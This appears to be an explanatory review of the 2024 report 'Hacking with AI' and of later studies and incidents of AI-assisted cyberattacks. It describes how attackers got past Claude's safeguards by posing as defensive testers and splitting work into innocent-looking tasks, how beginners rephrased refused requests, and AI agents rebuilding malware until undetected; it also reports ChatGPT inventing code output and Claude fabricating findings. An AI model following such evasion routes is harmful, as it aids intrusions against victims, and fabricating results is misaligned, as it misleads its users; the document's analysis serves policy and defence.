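# "Hacking with AI": the 2024 Atlantic Council report by Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott

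## What the report asked and how it looked for an answer

*Hacking with AI*, by Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott, is a report on how much generative AI helps people attack computer systems. Generative AI means systems that produce text, code, images, audio or video on request. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Atlantic Council, a nonpartisan policy organization in Washington, published the report on 15 February 2024 through its Cyber Statecraft Initiative, where Hamin and Scott were associate directors. Hamin had been a software engineer and a fellow in a US senator's office, and Scott worked on the security of open-source software and software supply chains.

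On 30 October 2023, a few months before the report, the Biden administration issued an executive order requiring developers and cloud providers to tell the federal government about the training of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models by their potential to threaten national security, for example by enabling automated cyberattacks. Hamin and Scott thought the debate around such rules lacked structure. People talked about "hacking" as one activity, and AI developers had commercial reasons to oversell their models and perhaps political ones to describe the risks in a particular way.

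Microsoft and OpenAI published evidence of actual misuse on 14 February 2024, the day before the report came out. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's services: one Russian, one North Korean, one Iranian and two Chinese. The Russian group, which Microsoft linked to military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text that it probably meant for spear-phishing, which is deceptive email aimed at a particular person. The Iranian group asked how an intruder might avoid detection on a compromised machine. Much of the groups' other use was translation, debugging and routine scripting.

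OpenAI closed the accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had seen a particularly new technique, and OpenAI repeated an earlier judgment that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI could already do. But both companies were reporting on their own users. Microsoft wrote only about models it monitors closely, so it would have missed a group running a model on its own hardware. Logs of what hackers asked a chatbot are also weak evidence of how much the answers helped them.

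### Two forerunners

Hamin and Scott cite two earlier attempts to answer their question. One is *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses the "kill chain", a model published by Lockheed Martin researchers in 2010 that describes an attack as a sequence of steps. The paper covers six steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, command and control, pivoting, and actions on objective. For these, it considers what machine learning might add to the automation that attackers already had.

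Two years before ChatGPT's release, they concluded that machine learning would add little for most attackers. Free software already scanned networks and matched known flaws to ready-made attack code, whereas machine learning was complicated and needed relevant data. They made an exception for spear-phishing and other social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), where they expected machine learning to increase the scale and success rate of attacks in the near term. In the longer term, their main candidate for helping attackers was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

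The other forerunner, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out only three weeks before *Hacking with AI*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published it on 24 January 2024 as a forecast for the following two years. It assesses uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools already available. The NCSC rated uplift for three kinds of attacker at five activities, including making exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others) and exfiltration (copying data out). On its scale, "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift".

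| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, including phishing and passwords | Making malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Other capable states, firms selling to states, organized crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
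| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | No uplift | Uplift |

NCSC assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as open sources, and Hamin and Scott remarked that the public version did not explain its reasoning in detail. Their findings largely agreed with it, but they showed how they reached them. They tied each rating to something specific that current models can do, cited the studies and accounts behind it, and ran an experiment. In a later assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of states and other groups access to AI-enabled intrusion.

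### Five phases and two questions

The frame for the analysis is MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It has 14 tactics, which Hamin and Scott folded into five attack phases:

- Reconnaissance: choosing targets and collecting information about them.
- Gaining access: getting a first foothold, either through social engineering or by exploiting a vulnerability, meaning a security flaw in software. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about is a zero-day.
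- Escalation and movement: acquiring further privileges and reaching more valuable systems.
- Impact: doing what the attacker came for, such as encrypting files for ransom or stealing data.
- Evading defenses: staying unnoticed for long enough to do the rest.

Merging the categories loses some detail. For instance, the NCSC rates exfiltration separately, while Hamin and Scott treat it as one kind of impact.

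At each phase, Hamin and Scott asked whether generative AI makes skilled attackers more capable, and whether it brings in new attackers or lets unskilled ones operate on a larger scale. They call skilled attackers "sophisticated actors" (especially state-backed hackers) and unskilled ones "unsophisticated actors" (beginners and opportunistic criminals). If AI helps the sophisticated, governments would worry about espionage and conflict. If it helps the unsophisticated, there would be more attacks, and they doubted organizations would cope well with a surge of even mediocre ones. Many organizations are already breached every year through simple deception or vulnerable software, and there is little reason to think existing attackers have exploited every opportunity.

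Hamin and Scott then listed six capabilities that might matter. Text generation could produce a phishing email, and text analysis could find useful facts about a company in its documents. Code generation means writing programs, and code analysis means examining them, including for flaws. Media generation could produce fake voice or video to impersonate someone. Operational instruction means teaching a user to do a task by breaking it into steps and answering questions along the way. They guessed that code generation would help hackers most if it became good enough, because code acts directly on computers.

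The report presents its answers in a grid with two rows and six columns. Gaining access has two columns, one for social engineering and one for vulnerability discovery. Each cell holds a yes, a no or a maybe. A second grid lists, for each phase, the capability whose improvement would create the most risk, and rates how likely that improvement is and how much it would matter. Autonomy, the degree to which an AI system carries out attack steps without human direction, is not an ATT&CK phase, and Hamin and Scott discuss it separately.

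Text analysis in reconnaissance shows how Hamin and Scott filled in a column. A chatbot with web search can compile a list of a company's employees somewhat faster than a person can, though it finds nothing that the person could not have found. They still entered "yes" for unsophisticated actors, who are short of time and not choosy about victims, so faster research lets them attack more organizations.

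Sophisticated actors usually know whom they are after, and they already have good tools for searching social media and leaked password databases. Faster searching helps them but does not let them do anything new. Hamin and Scott still answered "maybe" because an LLM might extract something from a very large body of data that human readers and keyword searches would both miss. The second grid rates the risk here as medium, since better text analysis was very likely but would have low impact. Hamin and Scott may not have entirely settled whether sophisticated actors gain from faster information gathering. The PDF's summary lists only low-skill and resource-poor actors as gaining from it, while in the summary of the web edition, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, both types gain, the poorer ones more.

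The "maybe" rating depends entirely on the comparison with existing tools, as do many of the other ratings. Uplift is the improvement over those tools, so a model can do a task well and still provide none. Port scanners and network mappers already probe a target's machines, and an expert has little reason to have a chatbot write a new one. Uplift also depends on accuracy, since a wrong IP address is no more useful than none. Hamin and Scott discuss a 2023 test in which ChatGPT answered questions about an organization's website, including its IP address, and point out that nobody had checked the answers. LLMs are prone to hallucination, which is false output stated as fact.

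The weakness of this kind of comparison is that beginners may not know a tool exists or how to use it. As Hamin and Scott acknowledge, a chatbot can help someone who has never heard of a port scanner by naming one and explaining how to run it. It is hard to tell from published accounts how much beginners gain in practice, because most accounts of hacking with ChatGPT came from experts who knew what to ask.

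### The experiment of June 2023

Hamin and Scott ran a week-long test in June 2023. Four people played online "war games", legal puzzles that teach the basics of penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission to find their weaknesses). Three had no coding experience and one had three years. Everyone took two paths. On the server path, players worked on a remote file system, finding hidden files, searching for secrets inside files or sending information out over a connection. On the web path, they tried to access hidden information on a website. Each level ended with a password that opened the next, harder one.

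For each level, a participant used either ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or Google Search and other web pages. Hamin and Scott recorded how long each level took, asked participants to rate its difficulty, and collected comments.

ChatGPT helped most on the simpler levels of the server path. Participants found it much faster to ask for the right command than to work it out from search results, and several liked being able to ask what the command did. It helped less on later levels, where they had to decrypt files or use credentials they had found to reach another server. These tasks were open-ended, and players who did not know what to ask got stuck. One participant said that ChatGPT made the puzzles far easier but that using Google gave them a better sense of what was going on.

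A worse problem appeared on the web path, where one hard level required players to recover a piece of text from its scrambled form by undoing the steps of a program. ChatGPT offered code that undid the steps in the wrong order. It also gave supposed results for code it had no way to run, and participants disagreed about whether it was running anything. In one case, it gave a supposedly reversed string with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, where a person checking by eye would look. One participant lost more than an hour to a false answer of this kind and called the chatbot's friendliness "kind of a false comfort," whereas people at least learn to be suspicious when search results contradict each other.

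ChatGPT's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests, also hindered beginners, especially when they asked for general guidance on an attack. Participants could often get round a refusal by asking differently, though. Hamin and Scott concluded that ChatGPT, as of June 2023, was not ready to be a novice hacker's co-pilot, although it was useful for small, well-defined pieces of code.

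This evidence is thin because four participants are too few to support any estimate. They were also not a random sample of beginners, since at least one had written for the Cyber Statecraft Initiative. Hamin and Scott collected times but didn't publish them, so "faster" is based on what participants said. They don't say how they decided who used which tool on which level. The levels also got harder as players went on, so it is hard to separate the tool's weakness from the task's difficulty.

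The experiment was also limited by its use of GPT-4's predecessor, even though GPT-4 had been out since March 2023. The most striking failure was that the chatbot, which could not run code, invented results. OpenAI added code execution soon afterwards. Hamin and Scott wrote in a footnote that repeating the experiment with newer models would be valuable. Both rows of the grid draw on published research, and the four players' experience informs only the row on unsophisticated actors.

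### Later studies of beginners

Meta ran a larger test within months of the report's publication. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, gave hacking challenges to 62 Meta staff, 31 of them experts and 31 novices. Each person worked for an hour with only search engines, then for an hour with Llama 3 405B as well. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (Hamin and Scott say "open model"). The AI made no statistically significant difference to how much people completed, and novices benefited marginally. Success rates varied so much from person to person that the test could have detected only a large effect. The hour with AI always came second, so practice could explain some of the gain.

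The best evidence on beginners with chatbots is a randomized trial that the research organization RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers gave 157 people of differing skill three attack chains to carry out, each a complete operation. Half had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI.

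On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Each half of the study had fewer than 80 people, split again by skill, so even the 18-point difference could be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

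Some of the details resemble those from 2023. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to start but didn't help equally at every later step. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, and 40 percent of that group needed three or more follow-ups to get past them. Although models had improved for two and a half years, a beginner's basic experience of using a chatbot had apparently changed less than one might expect.

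Studies of related skills point to larger gains. *Decompiling the Synergy* followed 24 novices and 24 experts for over 109 hours as they did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. With an LLM's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98 percent, to the experts' level, while the experts gained little. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested defensive skills by having 34 people sort phishing emails from genuine ones and 24 look for intrusions. With AI, the first group raised fewer false alarms and the second missed fewer attacks. Neither study had participants carry out an attack from beginning to end, which is where RAND's participants struggled.

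Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives further evidence from a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. About 73 percent of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and low-ranked teams in a hacking contest are not beginners.

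In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) came closest to repeating the 2023 games, but without the beginners. They connected GPT-4o directly to Bandit, a beginners' game on OverTheWire. Hamin and Scott used the same site but do not name their games. Of the 25 levels that worked with the set-up, the model solved 18 unaided and two more after small hints. It failed mostly on levels that needed several connected commands, and Bakker and Hastings blamed the one-command-at-a-time set-up more than any lack of hacking knowledge.

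Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND then did the same with their own, much harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), they gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code, an agent (a model connected to tools that takes a series of steps toward a goal without a person directing each one). Running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. The trial's participants were given eight hours and a chatbot. The researchers' prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human mainly stepped in when a process hung.

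No novices took part in this second study, so the claim in its title is an inference, though a fairly direct one, because anyone who can install the software can type the prompts. The software also changes what an experiment like the 2023 one would measure. Hamin and Scott's players had to know what to ask, judge the answer and run the command, and they ran into trouble at each step. An agent does nearly all of that work. However, nobody was defending the machines in RAND's challenges. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter attacks, which will make the tests much more expensive to build.

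## Where the report thought AI would help human hackers, and what happened

The table combines the two grids in Hamin and Scott's report. The "skilled" and "unskilled" columns show their answers for the AI of early 2024, and the other columns contain forecasts.

| Phase | Skilled attackers | Unskilled attackers | Capability to watch | Likelihood of improvement | Effect if it improves | Overall risk |
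|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes | Text analysis | High | Low | Medium |
| Gaining access: social engineering | Yes | Yes | Media generation | High | High | High |
| Gaining access: vulnerability discovery | No, but likely to improve | No | Code analysis and generation | Medium | High | High |
| Escalation and movement | No | Maybe, limited by reliability | Code analysis and generation | Low | High | Medium |
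| Impact | No | Maybe, limited by reliability | Code generation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Evading defenses | No, but likely to improve | No | Autonomy | Medium | High | High |

Social engineering is the only row in the table with a "yes" for both kinds of attacker. Hamin and Scott thought AI offered skilled attackers little other help yet, though they rated half of the future risks as high.

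### Reconnaissance

The report's "maybe" for skilled attackers depended on LLMs finding what other searches miss. Later accounts of state-backed hackers describe more ordinary uses. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last months of 2025, calls LLMs "essential tools" for these groups' research and targeting. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini, Google's LLM, to look up job roles and salaries at defense and security companies. Another group, which Google could not attribute to a country, used it to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector.

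That is better evidence than the chat logs of February 2024, because it connects what hackers asked with what they then did. AI still helped by increasing the speed and scale of their work, and Google had not seen any state-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities". So "maybe" remains a fair answer to the question Hamin and Scott asked. But a skilled group benefits if it can prepare more attacks in a month, even if the attacks are familiar.

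Hamin and Scott expected AI to help less with probing the target's own machines, since scanners already do that. According to Google, the Chinese group APT31 used Gemini to analyze vulnerabilities and test results and to draft testing plans for particular American targets. Comparing AI and scanners as rivals overlooks that a model can take over some of the work of interpreting the results, even though a scanner still has to do the probing.

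Hamin and Scott had also worried about accuracy. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each of 101 volunteers and write a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and inaccurate in 4 percent. The volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier to find the right person. The models never refused a request for this research. Hamin and Scott had predicted that such requests would be hard to block, because journalists and financial analysts also have good reasons to ask for a list of a company's staff.

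### Social engineering

Phishing was the most common way into data breaches in 2023, according to IBM figures that Hamin and Scott cite. The report's "yes" for skilled attackers is based on faked audio and video rather than LLM-written phishing emails. Two studies, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues and a test by the security-training company Hoxhunt, found that LLM-written emails got fewer clicks than human-written ones, though Hamin and Scott point out that the human writers were fairly expert. LLMs might still help people who have no experience of phishing or a poor command of the target's language, and anyone who wants to send a lot of tailored emails quickly.

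Heiding's team had also estimated that, for an attacker with an LLM, an ordinary phishing attack cost $0.25 and a fully automated spear-phishing attack $0.34, so ordinary phishing no longer saved much money.

A year later, the result for emails had changed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers around universities, offered them $5 and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly divided the volunteers into four groups and counted clicks on a link.

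| Emails | How the researchers produced them | People who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Existing spam, edited until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the profile | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person able to intervene | 56% |

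The researchers concluded that AI now performed as well as human experts. With about 25 people in each group, however, a measured rate of 54 percent could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI tailored each email to one person's interests and projects while the experts wrote a single email for 25 people. An expert with the same profiles and enough time might have done better. The volunteers had also just signed up to receive emails, which probably made them less wary.

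But automation saves time. One human-written email could work for the whole group because everyone in it was a student or researcher. It would not work on thousands of people with different jobs, whereas the AI can write a separate email to each of them. Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences. It lets skilled attackers send more phishing emails, and unskilled attackers send more and better ones.

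Defenders can use the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how it would perform on a real inbox.

Hamin and Scott's evidence on deepfakes, meaning faked audio or video of real people, was anecdotal. They cite a television report on voice cloning and a 2022 fraud. In the fraud, hackers posed as an executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on video calls and persuaded leaders of cryptocurrency projects to pay a "fee".

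Many more cases have since come to light. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, grades reported attacks by how good the evidence of AI use is. Its top grade, "confirmed", requires a statement from someone such as the victim or the AI provider, backed by evidence. Confirmed cases include a deepfake video call at the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong in January 2024, an attempt that April to imitate the voice of LastPass's chief executive, and a North Korean who posed as an IT worker at the security company KnowBe4. The tracker gives its lowest grade, "suspected", to a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice in 2023.

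These cases are consistent with the report's "yes" for both kinds of attacker. They are weaker evidence of how often deepfakes work, because several of the best-known cases from 2024, including those at WPP, Ferrari and Wiz, appear in the tracker as attempts.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, and people quickly blamed AI. The next day, Sinkewicz (2026) reported a warning from Eric Schiffer in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

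Binance gave its own account a few days later, which Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) summarizes. The hackers spent months getting into the company's systems through fake job interviews, a developer tool they had tampered with and Binance's internal AI tools, which they had compromised. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI.

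This fits the known facts better than the talk of a bloodbath. The FBI blames North Korea, whose hackers often pose as recruiters. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe these hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That is plausible, given what Google saw them do with Gemini, but this belief is about North Korean hackers in general and doesn't establish how they robbed Binance. But Binance could investigate only its own systems, so it might never find out if the hackers had a chatbot prepare their side of the interviews.

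The theft also falls partly outside Hamin and Scott's grid, which covers AI as the attacker's tool. When discussing autonomy, they mention only briefly that hackers might take over AI systems defenders had installed.

### Vulnerability discovery

Hamin and Scott wrote that existing research offered no "immediate cause for concern (or excitement)" about LLMs finding vulnerabilities. They had three main pieces of evidence:

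- In 2021, OpenAI compared Codex, its model for code, with conventional scanners that check source code without running it. Codex did poorly even against rudimentary scanners, and the researchers found no case where using it gave better or more efficient results.
- A 2023 study had GPT-3.5 look for vulnerabilities in Java code. It did not do significantly better than a "dummy classifier", which guesses according to how common each kind of flaw is.
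- OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a model that could explain some flaws if the code was short enough to fit into its input. It was worse than existing tools at finding new flaws, and poor at writing exploits.

Hamin and Scott expected models to get better at finding flaws in code. Another 2023 study had trained models on a large collection of flawed code. None became reliable, but more data helped up to a point, and the collection was still small by LLM standards. The US defense research agency DARPA had also just launched a competition to build AI systems that find and fix flaws, and attackers could use any such system too.

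Unskilled attackers got a "no" for a different reason. They rarely use zero-days, because it is easier to deceive someone or exploit a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched. Hamin and Scott thought AI might help these attackers modestly by writing simple exploits for known flaws, but the grid has no column for that.

By mid-2026, AI was finding flaws in large numbers. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of its Chrome browser released that June, with help from internal AI tools (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years*). The previous 23 versions, released over two years, had fixed 1,036 in total. Some of the increase may reflect extra effort by Google's engineers, but it would be hard to explain if AI were worse than rudimentary scanners at finding flaws.

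The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes an exploit from May 2026 that Google believes criminals developed with AI. They planned to use it on a mass scale. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, quoting Fortune, adds that Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the flaw first, and that it doesn't think the criminals used Gemini. The month before, Anthropic had delayed the release of its Mythos model out of concern about misuse. Hamin and Scott had named well-resourced criminal groups, along with states, as likely beneficiaries if AI became good at developing such exploits.

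The effect on the number of attacks is harder to see. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as summarized in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), reports that attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Paganini's *Google GTIG* (2026) gives yearly totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The monthly rate in 2026 was therefore about a third higher than in 2023, when the best available models were poor at this work.

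These counts alone do not show that AI caused the rise. The total fluctuates from year to year, falling by about a fifth in 2024 and partly recovering in 2025. Investigators may also have become better at noticing zero-days, or a few groups may have been unusually busy.

Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to "n-days", flaws that are already public. It counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. If those totals include zero-days, zero-days account for only about three of the seven extra each month. Google's analysts think it is possible, but not established, that attackers are using LLMs to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits. If they are right, AI's largest effect on exploitation so far has been on known flaws, which Hamin and Scott discussed but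 left out of the grid.

Defenders' use of AI can add to this problem. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Announcements of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, which gives attackers more flaws to choose from and adds to defenders' patching work. Attackers have used only about one in 431 of them.

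The flaws that AI finds seem to be worse than average. Half of those that Google attributes to AI let an attacker remotely run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at sensitive systems. The difference in risk ratings is mostly between low and medium. Of the AI-found flaws, 58 percent are medium risk, compared with 28 percent of the others, but only about 3 percent of either group rank higher.

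### Escalation and movement

Once inside, attackers usually steal more passwords or reuse stolen login data to reach other systems. Hamin and Scott found few public accounts of AI helping with this and could not tell whether AI-written code would improve on attackers' existing tools. They answered "maybe" for unskilled attackers largely because ChatGPT was good at simple commands for searching files in the 2023 experiment.

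Hamin and Scott's forecast for escalation is inconsistent. In the text, they name gaining access and escalation as the phases most at risk from better models, because both depend on finding flaws and writing exploits, and they say this risk "seems likely to materialize". In the grid, they list the same capabilities to watch for vulnerability discovery and escalation, but they rate the chance of improvement as medium for the first and low for the second. Perhaps they expected slower progress on tasks specific to escalation, but they don't explain. A medium rating would presumably have made escalation a high risk overall, as it did for vulnerability discovery.

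Later intrusions support the report's text. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), CSET analyst Jessica Ji said that AI companies had improved their models' coding skills, which led to a "dramatic increase" in the models' ability to do security work, such as analyzing large amounts of code. The grid lists that improvement as unlikely. Google had already seen state-backed groups use Gemini for help after breaking in, and by November 2026 it was seeing attackers use teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). Claude Code also completed whole attack chains in RAND's tests.

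There is still less evidence here than for gaining access. Reports of real attacks often give the number of victims but not how far the intruders got into each victim's systems, or which part of that work the AI did.

### Impact

Hamin and Scott thought AI would add little to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. ChatGPT refused direct requests to write it. People could get the parts by asking for them separately, but only if they already understood how ransomware works, which beginners generally don't. More importantly, criminals had little need to write their own, because "ransomware-as-a-service" providers sell it ready-made.

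This is a good argument about the people who buy ransomware, but it leaves out the people who write it. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists two confirmed cases of AI use from 2025, a "no-code" ransomware service in January and a novice building malware in March. It also rates the evidence on FunkSec, a ransomware operation from December 2024, as strong. If AI lets more people become suppliers, it can affect the ransomware market even if the customers never use a chatbot. These cases don't show that the resulting ransomware is better than what was already on sale.

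The report's "no" for skilled attackers has held up reasonably well, partly because the final step is often easy. Forlini reports that in October 2026, a hacker used an AI model to attack the coding platform OpenCode and got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of its users. The intruders then simply spent the users' money, as much as $1,700 in some cases.

Stealing data unnoticed takes more skill. The NCSC predicted that AI would help hackers do this but did not explain its prediction, and Hamin and Scott found little written on the subject. Google has since reported that state-backed groups use Gemini to help with data theft, among other tasks, but has not shown that they steal more or get caught less as a result.

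## Attacks carried out by AI without a human at each step

For most of their report, Hamin and Scott treat AI as a tool that a human hacker uses for one task at a time. In their section on autonomy, they consider what would change if an LLM could carry out a series of tasks. Such an agent repeatedly prompts itself to decide what to do next. If it were told to get into a network, it would work out the steps, write and run code for each one, look at the results and keep trying.

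The main benefit of AI agents in reconnaissance and gaining access would be scale. Scanners already probe huge numbers of machines, but they follow a fixed routine. One person with many agents could have each write its own phishing campaign or probe a different system, adjusting to what it found.

Skilled attackers would gain more from more capable agents. The danger would be greatest if agents matched or beat skilled humans and worked at machine speed. Less skilled attackers might need only "an army of simple bots" that tested systems for common flaws and then stole or encrypted files.

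### Evading defenses

The report's grid of future risks lists autonomy as the capability to watch only under evading defenses. An intruder's software usually has to contact a server the attacker controls to get instructions or send back stolen data. Defenders often catch intrusions by noticing these connections, and software that could make its own decisions would need fewer of them. If the model ran on the victim's own machine, the software would be even harder to notice because it would not have to connect to an online model. Hamin and Scott thought this would probably become possible, since developers were already adapting LLMs to run on laptops and phones.

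LLMs offered more modest help with evasion at the time. In 2023, the security researcher Aaron Mulgrew described using ChatGPT to create malware that avoided detection. But Mulgrew knew how security products worked and asked for each evasive feature explicitly. Hamin and Scott concluded that such help might save an experienced attacker some time, but that it was too soon to say it would help a beginner.

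"Hacking with AI" also discusses BlackMamba, a demonstration program that used ChatGPT to write new malicious code each time it ran. Security software that looks for a signature, a known pattern in a program's code, would have nothing to match. One security product reportedly failed to flag it. Other researchers replied that such products also have other ways to recognize malware, so they could still catch a program like this.

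### The verdict of 2024

Hamin and Scott found no evidence yet that LLMs could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention. They relied mainly on *AgentBench*, a 2023 test in which Xiao Liu and colleagues gave 27 models a range of computer tasks. GPT-4 did best, completing 42 percent of command-line tasks, such as answering questions about files, and 29 percent of web-browsing tasks, such as finding a product and adding it to a shopping cart. Liu and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 was not yet a "practically usable agent".

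These rates might have been good enough for reconnaissance, where a failed attempt matters little. A whole attack is much harder because each step depends on the ones before. An agent with a 42 percent chance at each of five steps, and only one try at each, would complete all five about 1 percent of the time. AgentBench was only indirect evidence, though. Its tasks were not attacks, and real attackers can often try again.

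Hamin and Scott warned that their conclusion might not last, though they called the timeline highly uncertain. Companies wanted agents for ordinary business, such as booking flights, so investment in the field would continue. People also tend to discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. The first serious challenge to their conclusion came 19 months later.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

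In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive testing. They also divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate individually.

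Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security software, so the group's own work was largely connecting them to Claude.

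Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, a figure that met with skepticism, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests but did not show the calculation. It also named no victims, which made its account hard for outsiders to check. The remaining 10 to 20 percent included the most important decisions, so the figure doesn't measure how much control the AI had. But the main finding does not depend on the exact percentage, because at its peak the operation made several requests per second, faster than anyone could type them.

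Hallucination was still a problem for the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. One of Hamin and Scott's beginners had lost more than an hour to a similar failing, but a well-resourced espionage group is much better able to catch such errors.

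Claude did most of the work in several phases of the campaign's real intrusions, and Hamin and Scott had seen no evidence in 2024 that an LLM could do that. However, a person still approved the most important transitions, so this was not quite an attack without human intervention. Whether the campaign overturned the 2024 conclusion depends on how strictly one reads that conclusion.

### Malware rebuilt until it went undetected

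Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated attack steps, often through several agents working together. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

Anthropic links one case of using AI to evade defenses to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. Their AI agents monitored whether security products had started to detect the hackers' malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it, then prepared it for use again. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

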